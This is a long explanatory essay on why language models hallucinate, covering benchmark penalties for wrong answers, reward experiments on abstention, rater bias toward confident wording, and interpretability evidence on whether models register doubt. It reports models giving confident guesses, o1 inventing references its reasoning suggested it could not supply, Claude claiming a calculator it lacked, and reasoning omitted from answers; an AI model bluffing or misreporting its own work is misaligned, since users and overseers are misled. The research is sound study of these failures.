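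If the right penalty varies, any single figure will be wrong for many uses, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. In Wei and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o1-preview got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o1-preview scores −5.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2. With a penalty above about 1.15, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher. Wei and colleagues called the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

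Kalai and colleagues respond that evaluators should test models at several penalties and state each one in the question. A model can then adapt to the penalty, and one model may do best at all of them. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Still, the difficulty of choosing a penalty is a poor reason to choose zero, which suits only uses where errors do no harm. Some comparisons also hardly depend on the exact penalty. For example, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini rank in the same order at every penalty above 0.04.

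Penalties may also reward models for saying too little. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1 and found that only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. They reply that such caution is rare, since the most reticent model still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most reticent 65%. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers had not yet had a chance to tune their models to the new score.

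A better reply is that the program did well because the questions were so hard. Jackson and colleagues filtered them for difficulty, and Wei and colleagues kept a SimpleQA question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. On the everyday questions that such filters remove, a model that never answered would fall far behind. Even on a hard test, never answering is the best policy only for a model whose chance of being right never exceeds the threshold. Any other model scores higher by answering when its chance is above the threshold, provided it can tell when that is. If it can't tell, its developer might still raise its penalized score by training it to abstain more often on all questions. This would also lower its accuracy, which is a good reason to publish both figures.

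## Whether scoring teaches models a habit of guessing

A benchmark score doesn't change a model unless someone acts on it. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", although most encourage guessing. Observation 1 shows which responses score best under binary grading, but not how a model comes to give them.

There are three ways scoring could teach models to guess. Developers may use a right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that training makes guessing more common. The people who rate answers, and the models that imitate their ratings, may give higher ratings to answers that sound sure. Or developers may choose training data, methods and finished models by accuracy, and so discard changes that made a model guess less. Researchers have tested rewards in controlled experiments and measured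 what raters prefer. The case for selection by developers rests mostly on argument and a few suggestive examples.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains an early and much-cited piece of evidence in a pair of charts. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A to D. It then grouped the choices by probability and checked how often the choices in each group were right. The probabilities generally matched the results before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

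The charts show little about guessing, because the questions offered no way to abstain. They also can't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward, because OpenAI's post-training relied on human preferences and on automatic graders that applied written safety rules. That post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated, but it also greatly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness built around common misconceptions.

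Kalai and Vempala reprint the charts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the preprint of their earlier proof, and comment that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. This fits the theory of pretraining errors, in which a model that never errs must be badly calibrated. Worse calibration can therefore accompany either more guessing or less.

A later paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, narrows down which kind of training harms calibration. It tested three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate sample answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse. Imitation training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which penalizes misplaced confidence, while preference training has no such penalty. No grader marked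 answers right or wrong, so preference training alone can harm calibration.

### Experiments that change the reward

A better test holds the model and the questions fixed and changes only the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. One copy of the model earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Another copy also had to state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and its reward was

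c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward comes to p² − (q − p)². The model does best by picking the most probable answer and stating q = p. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, claiming certainty earns 0.2 on average, and saying "60%" earns 0.36. A random birthday offered with a confidence of 1/365 still earns slightly more than nothing. This reward therefore discourages bluffing but leaves guessing alone.

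The two copies were almost equally accurate, at 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the calibration reward. But their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the calibration reward. On six other sets of questions, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21.

It is less clear that the right-or-wrong reward caused the overconfidence. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.53 on the main task, and training with that reward reduced it. Training increased the error only on the other question sets, where the untrained model's error was 0.40. These numbers fit a trained model that claims complete certainty every time. Such a model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, and the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on 37% of the main task and 46% of the other questions.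 The untrained model's figures suggest that it already claimed about 93% confidence on average. Training seems to have removed its little remaining doubt, and the apparent improvement on the main task came from higher accuracy.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured abstention directly in *TruthRL*. Their training method samples a group of responses to each question, then reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions and wrong answers both score −1. If a group contains only these, none is above average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the group also contains a correct answer, training makes abstaining less likely. This reward therefore never makes abstaining more likely. If an abstention instead scores 0 and an error −1, training makes abstaining more likely whenever a group contains both but no correct answer.

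They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with each reward and tested it on four sets of factual questions. In some tests the model also received documents found by a search. The table gives averages over the four sets. Its last column shows, among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of those not right |
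|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no documents | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, no documents | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Errors penalized, no documents | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| None, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 87% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Errors penalized, with documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 34% |

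The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention in both settings. Wrong answers rose by ten points without documents. They fell by six with documents because the model had learned to find more of the answers. The number of hallucinations is therefore a poor measure of whether training has taught a model to guess, since it also depends on how much the model has learned.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering should be worthwhile above a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being right. On one test set, the model with documents abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Abstentions rose with the reward, as the scoring arithmetic predicts, which is very direct evidence of the reward's influence.

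The habit can also spread beyond the training questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 solvable competition maths problems and rewarded only correct solutions. They then tested the models on problems that lacked a vital piece of information. In one test, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, although the training contained only maths.

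When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, refusals rose to 85% on the same test and to 99% on the factual questions. Accuracy fell by up to seven points on the solvable sets, though on one of them it did not fall. However, an unanswerable problem differs from a question about an unknown birthday because a careful reader can tell from the problem itself that something is missing.

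Other experiments also suggest that scoring affects how often models guess. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the reward for Qwen3-8B so that expressing uncertainty no longer counted as a failure. The model, which had rarely abstained before, then abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Most were questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

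Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in training that scores correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. Early on, the model gets most questions wrong, so most groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, and training keeps reinforcing the abstentions. The model may stop trying before it has discovered which questions it can answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so it can't easily recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines the same kind of collapse.

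*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to keep agents that search for information from learning to refuse too often. It gives a smaller reward for refusing on questions the agent often gets right, and reduces that reward further if the agent starts refusing too much. The need for these adjustments suggests a practical reason, apart from leaderboards, for developers to prefer right-or-wrong rewards, which are simpler and don't encourage a model to refuse.

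All these experiments used small open models. They show that a right-or-wrong reward can teach guessing and that a different reward can largely undo it. The share of leading chatbots' guessing that comes from right-or-wrong rewards depends on the mix of rewards used to train them, which their developers don't publish in full.

### Raters who dislike hedging

Binary grading doesn't reward a model for presenting a guess as certain, but human raters may. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, the stand-in for human raters, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The reward model scored the opening phrases of answers to questions about capital cities. The phrases named no city, so the scores can't reflect whether the answer was right. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm sure it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86.

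The human judgements behind that reward model lean the same way, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters disliked doubt without particularly favouring certainty. Some of this may have been sound judgement, because models hedge more often when they are wrong, and raters who rejected hedged answers may have been objecting to the errors.

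A model that drops "I think" will sound confident even without adding "I'm certain". In an experiment in the same study, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that every reward model it tested was biased towards answers that stated high confidence, though the strength of the bias varied. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback also consistently gave confidence scores that were too high. Both studies are from 2024, and the companies may since have changed their instructions to raters.

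Raters who prefer confident wording may still accept "I don't know". When models answered without documents in tests by Wei, Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback raised Llama's abstention rate from 14.8% to 21.5% and left a Qwen model's at about 16%. The right-or-wrong reward brought both rates close to zero. Raters' preferences therefore better explain why models word their guesses confidently than why they guess instead of abstaining.

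### Developers who choose by accuracy

Kalai and colleagues emphasize selection most, because developers rely on scores throughout a model's development. A company could therefore end up with a model that guesses without ever using a benchmark's scoring rule as a reward.

Their *Nature* article includes an experiment that shows how this could happen. They asked four leading models each SimpleQA question twice and had each model judge whether its own two answers agreed. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it said "I don't know". GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also dropped from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check for all four models, even though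 it would raise their scores if each wrong answer lost a point.

Kalai and colleagues don't name a company that turned down such an improvement because accuracy fell. Their check also needs three calls to the model instead of one, which might put a developer off anyway. In a partial counterexample, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA, presumably because the company valued the large drop in errors or the gains on other tests.

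Companies have also begun to advertise low hallucination rates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% a few hours later. It also changed the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The company evidently expects customers to compare hallucination rates as well as accuracy, though this doesn't show how much weight accuracy carries inside the company.

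### Unfamiliar facts and poor self-knowledge

A rival explanation, associated with a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, is that the habit of guessing comes from fine-tuning models on facts that are new to them. A model trained to imitate answers it had no way of knowing may learn to produce answers whether or not it knows them. This training involves no scoring, since nobody grades the model's own responses.

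Wei, Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they trained Llama to imitate correct answers, without documents, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% and its abstentions fell to zero. This was worse than the result with the right-or-wrong reward. They suggest that unfamiliar answers caused this, but the training examples also never showed the model abstaining, which could have had the same effect. The fine-tuning also did broader damage, cutting accuracy on school maths problems from 83.0% to 16.3%.

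They also relabelled the hardest questions, training the model to reply "I don't know" to any question for which none of 256 sampled responses was correct. Wrong answers fell to 33.5%, but right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. Unfamiliar facts may well also cause guessing, but they can't explain the difference between the two reward experiments, which used the same starting model and training questions.

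Perhaps models guess because they can't tell what they know, in which case rewarding them for abstaining at the right moments would help little. Shi and colleagues found some support for this in their smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After training with unanswerable problems, it still declined only 4% of such problems in one test, while the three larger models declined 79% to 85%.

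One can check this for larger models by measuring how many right answers they lose when they learn to abstain. With the right-or-wrong reward and no documents, Llama answered everything and got 36.7% right. With a penalty for errors, it abstained on 48.5% of questions and lost 5.7 points of accuracy, whereas abstaining on the same number at random would have lost it about 18. The Qwen model was less accurate in choosing which questions to skip. It abstained on 68.5% and lost 10 points, compared with about 20 for random abstention. Both models could tell to some extent which answers were likely to be wrong, but they gave those answers anyway under the right-or-wrong reward.

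### Why companies' models differ

If leaderboards shape this habit, we might expect models from companies that face the same leaderboards to guess about equally often. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it argued that grading without penalties gives both models and "the labs training them" an incentive to attempt every question. The benchmark's hallucination rate, calculated like the last column of the table above, measures how much models do this.

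The hallucination rate separates a model's tendency to answer from its knowledge, but it isn't the share of answers that are false. A model with 70% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 60% answers 18% of all questions wrongly. A model with 30% accuracy and a lower rate of 40% answers more of them wrongly, 28%. A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model answered despite low confidence, because wrong answers given with high confidence count the same way.

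Rates differ widely among the leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 59% and 4%.

Models from a single company can differ as much. Applying the same measure to Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results gives about 97% for o4-mini, 86% for GPT-5 and 25% for GPT-5-mini, all from OpenAI. Leaderboards alone can't explain these differences, since all three models faced much the same ones. Companies also don't seem to build one fixed approach to guessing into every model they release.

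The incentive account is consistent with these differences if it is limited to the claim that caution lowers accuracy scores. Companies may then differ in how much accuracy they are willing to give up. The loss also appears to be modest. GPT-5-mini's caution, for example, lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA by about six points. A loss of that size can change a model's place in a ranking, but a company can still sell the model. On this reading, leaderboards give developers a reason to tolerate guessing, and the amount of guessing in a released model is partly the developer's choice.

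The incentive account would have stronger support if models guessed less after the scoring changed. Google's models may be an example. On SimpleQA in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it didn't get right. By October, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right on AA-Omniscience, which by then counted towards Artificial Analysis's main index. But the two tests use different questions, and Google may have had other reasons for the change. OpenAI had already produced the more cautious GPT-5-mini before AA-Omniscience existed, so developers can make models more cautious without a new leaderboard.

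Some of the gap between companies could come from ability, because a model that judges its own knowledge well can abstain often without losing many right answers. The published rates don't show how much of the gap comes from ability and how much from training rewards. In the reward experiments, though, small models that already had some ability to tell when they would be wrong became far more cautious once an abstention scored higher than an error. The companies behind the leading models could also score abstentions above errors in training.

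## What it means for a model to register that it is unsure

Kalai and colleagues write that models "sometimes guess when uncertain". Calling such a guess a bluff makes sense only if the model registers its uncertainty, meaning that an internal state, or a pattern in its outputs, tracks how likely its answer is to be wrong.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a blog post from March 2026, argues that "the AI knows what it's doing" when it makes something up, like a student who fakes a history essay. The author dropped the post's original title, "Lies, Not Hallucinations", because the model has no better answer to hide.

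Evidence that a model registers uncertainty comes in five forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The model's answers vary when someone repeats the question.
2. A researcher can predict from the model's internal activity that its answer will probably be wrong.
3. The model states low confidence when asked.
4. An internal signal of low confidence affects whether the model answers.
5. The model writes down doubts in its reasoning and leaves them out of its answer.

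A model can show one of these without the others. For example, it might state low confidence whenever someone asks and still answer every question.

### Answers that vary

The simplest check is to ask the question several times. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used to detect made-up answers across many kinds of task. A researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and estimates each group's probability, p. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) compute the entropy as the average of −log p over the groups. DeepSeek-V3's three dates make three groups with p = 1/3 each, so the entropy is about 1.1 (with natural logarithms). If the model had answered "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July", there would be one group with p = 1 and an entropy of 0.

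The method works without knowing the right answer. But because it detects inconsistency, it misses a model that is consistently wrong, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*.

Researchers can also read a model's probabilities directly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to the option it chose. They then measured how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher probability than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-4o scored 0.90, while Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scored only 0.62.

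Variation in a model's answers is weak evidence of doubt, since the rolls of a die vary too. A model can give one answer without representing the range of answers it could have given. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) show how little a model needs in order to guess. They gave older models the opening of a list of 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an artist who doesn't exist, and of similar lists about other invented subjects. The Pythia models, which had only been through pretraining, never abstained, though the prompt left them little room to decline. Made-up items were about 15% of the output from models with fewer than a billion parameters, which mostly repeated themselves, and over 30% from larger ones.

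A model can also be wrong when its answers don't vary. Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that models make with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly. They began with questions a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the prompt slightly, for example by adding a message from a child who wanted help with a big school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the cut-off.

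Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, did worse. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The same questions tended to produce these errors under a second prompt, so the errors weren't just noise.

This is good evidence that confident errors exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Simhi and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the model didn't know, which probably cause most hallucinations. Their second prompt also describes Bob, the weaker of two students, who only needs to pass and would do better to guess than leave a blank. A model that gives a wrong answer there may be predicting Bob's answer with justified certainty. The child's prompt has no such character, so its results are more convincing.

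### Errors that a probe can predict

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses a simple formula to predict from these activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. To build one, researchers record the activations for many questions, label each question by whether the model got it right, and fit the formula to those labels. They then test the probe on new questions.

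Probes can often predict whether a model will be right before it has produced anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reads the activations at the last token of a programming task and predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting long prompts. The study therefore also removes the linear effect of length from the activations. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) similarly finds directions in the activations that separate the facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong.

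It is harder to show that a probe detects information that isn't in the model's visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) stopped a reasoning model after 48 tokens, when most of its responses didn't yet state an answer. Among 412 such responses, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. But only 45 of these answers were wrong, so the estimate is rough. Another language model, fine-tuned to predict success from the visible text, did about as well across questions, so the probe may have detected mainly how hard a question looked. Difficulty can't explain all of the signal, though, because some remained when the study compared two answers to the same question.

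In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence against a general signal of error. They argue that probes detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that a model can do this and still be wrong. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may draw on that association and wrongly say he was born there, but a model that says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland may have nothing to recall about her.

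To tell the two kinds of error apart, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, like the one about Obama, and otherwise as unassociated. On Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones, the low end of which is no better than chance. When a model wrongly says "Chicago", its activations look much like those for a correct answer.

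### Decodable by a researcher, available to the model

If a probe predicts an error, the activations contain information about it, but the researcher needed thousands of answers marked right or wrong to locate that information. Similarly, a doctor can detect an illness from a blood test before the patient feels anything.

The Astral Codex Ten post skips this step. Its evidence is that features related to deception, meaning patterns of activation that researchers have matched to that concept, become active while a model hallucinates. A commenter objects that human brains also work differently during true and false memories without the person knowing it. The commenter cites two brain-imaging studies, by Cabeza and colleagues (2001) and Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in which neural responses differed even though people judged the true and false memories alike. The commenter also quotes a textbook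 description of confabulation as "honest lying", in which patients fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them.

The comparison shows that an internal difference isn't enough to infer awareness, but it doesn't show that language models are like these patients. A patient who confabulates may keep to the story when challenged, whereas a chatbot will often admit doubt if asked. The deception features also might not be specific to deception, since a pattern that is active during lies could also be active when a model writes fiction or role-play.

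Researchers can test whether the information is available to a model by training the model to use it to abstain. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. The model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones. The reward experiments, in which Llama and Qwen learned to abstain selectively, support the first result. The models could therefore learn to use the information about obscure subjects when refusing, but this doesn't show that they were using it before the training.

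### Confidence when asked

The model can also rate its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues provided early support for this idea in 2022. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, Kadavath's team found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that language models could often recognize their own false claims. They wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly, then defended their answers with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues think the models committed to an early error and then produced claims that supported it.

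But a model may form an assessment only when asked for one, just as people may notice that they are unsure only when someone says "Are you sure?" Kumaran and colleagues provide evidence that the assessment partly exists earlier. They showed each model its own answer in a separate run and had it choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In Gemma 3 27B, activations from just before the original answer accounted for 39% of the variation in these ratings, so its confidence was partly formed before it answered. The same activations were a poor guide to whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59.

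A model's stated confidence depends heavily on its training, as Damani and colleagues found when they rewarded a Qwen model for calibration. A model that outputs "95%" may therefore contain better information about how likely its answer is to be right, which it has not yet been trained to report.

### Doubt that affects whether a model answers

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether confidence influences behaviour. They gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions again, with a fifth option to choose if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence from the first round, when it couldn't abstain, predicted which questions it would skip far better than their difficulty or wording did. An extra ten percentage points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. At a confidence of about 77%,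 it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

GPT-4o nevertheless made poor use of the signal. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question. If it had skipped the same number of questions at random, it would have got 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, only slightly worse than its actual result. It could have identified the doubtful answers much better by using its probabilities. The poor result may be partly due to the instructions, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

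A correlation between confidence and abstention could have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the confidence signal directly. They took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, then subtracted the low-confidence group's average activations from the high-confidence group's. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions pushes the model towards confidence, and subtracting it pushes the model towards doubt. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence.

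This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses something like confidence, but it has a weakness. The researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of option 5, which was to abstain. The 25 low-confidence questions were therefore partly questions on which Gemma had come close to abstaining. The push may have acted in part on Gemma's tendency to choose option 5, which would make the change in how often it abstained less surprising. The estimate that confidence mediated 67% of the effect has the same problem, because Gemma abstained exactly when option 5 had the highest probability.

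Another of their results avoids this problem. The models' ratings of their own answers, collected before there was any option to abstain, also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed, even after the researchers took the answer probabilities into account. Some self-assessment therefore seems to affect whether these models answer, at least when the prompt lets them abstain. It doesn't always have much effect, though. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

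### When a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decline questions, and described it on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the chatbot which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a definite record of him.

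The researchers found "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default when a user asks the model a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while "known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress them. For "Michael Jordan" the suppression is strong, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

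The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar to the model but the fact in question is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. The familiar-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the familiar-name features strongly enough made the model decline to answer about Karpathy too.

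This looks more like an error than a bluff. Someone who bluffs has doubts and answers anyway. Here, the circuit responded to a familiar name as if it were knowledge of the paper, which suppressed the signal that would have produced "I can't answer." People make a similar mistake when they feel sure they can name a familiar actor's films and then name one he wasn't in. A probe might still detect that something was wrong from the weaker activation for Karpathy, but in this circuit that activation suppressed the refusal just as real knowledge would have.

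The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. They needed unusually strong interventions to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They also examined only a few prompts in one model. Other hallucinations may have other causes. For example, a model may register doubt but answer anyway because some tendency to answer is stronger.

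### Doubt written in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, though users may not see all of it. If a model writes in its reasoning that it doesn't know the answer and then responds as if it does, the case for calling the response a bluff is much stronger. OpenAI published an example in the system card for o1, its report on the model's safety tests. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asked for papers on the problem. OpenAI says o1's reasoning suggested that it knew it couldn't find or make up references, but it gave some anyway. A quick search for the first one found no such paper.

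To find such cases at scale, researchers need to recognize doubt in different styles of writing. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) asks several models for words that express uncertainty and words that express checking. It keeps the words most of the models agree on, then adapts the lists to each model's vocabulary. It scores a piece of reasoning by the ratio of doubting to checking, because a doubt that the model then checks differs from one it leaves alone. Other researchers instruct models to express doubt. One prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asks the model to show in its reasoning when it is missing a key piece of information. Doubt that a model expresses on request is weaker evidence of a bluff than doubt it expresses unprompted.

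Answers often leave out what the reasoning contains. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models questions with hints and found, using keywords, that they mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning. The thoughts changed its answers, but the model gave other explanations when asked why. Neither study concerned doubts about facts, but a model that leaves out hints may well leave out doubts too.

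A model's doubt can also fade before it answers, in which case a confident answer isn't hiding any. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning went on, the probability of the final answer rose almost equally fast whether that answer was right or wrong. According to the study, the reasoning gradually settles on a conclusion, and the text already written makes that conclusion more probable. A model that writes "I'm not sure" at the start may therefore assign high probability to a wrong answer at the end without having learned anything new.

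A model can also guess without writing down any doubt. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a real computation. They call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making something up without regard for whether it is true, and someone can do that without first having a doubt.

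### How many hallucinations involve registered doubt

Nobody has tested one representative set of hallucinations for all five kinds of evidence. The available shares come from different models and questions, so they are only rough estimates.

Most wrong answers about obscure facts seem to change when the question is repeated. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 each SimpleQA question twice, about two-thirds of its wrong answers changed on the second attempt, compared with about a seventh of its right ones. The other third or so of the wrong answers stayed the same, so asking again did not expose them.

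The share of errors that a probe could detect depends on what people ask about. Cheang and colleagues found that 84% of Llama's errors and 86% of Mistral's were unassociated, the kind that detectors catch fairly well. But for the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, Llama made associated errors on 14% of questions and unassociated errors on 34%, so about three in ten of its errors on famous subjects were the kind that looks like true recall. If the researchers had set a lower cut-off, they would have classed more errors as associated.

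The stated-confidence figures of 67% and 87% come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which are now old, answering questions designed to provoke a particular mistake. An overconfident model, like Damani and colleagues' Qwen before its training, would express doubt about far fewer of its errors. No one has counted how often a hallucination occurs because a signal of doubt was present but too weak to stop the answer. The signal was suppressed in the Karpathy case, but a handful of traced prompts can't show how typical that is.

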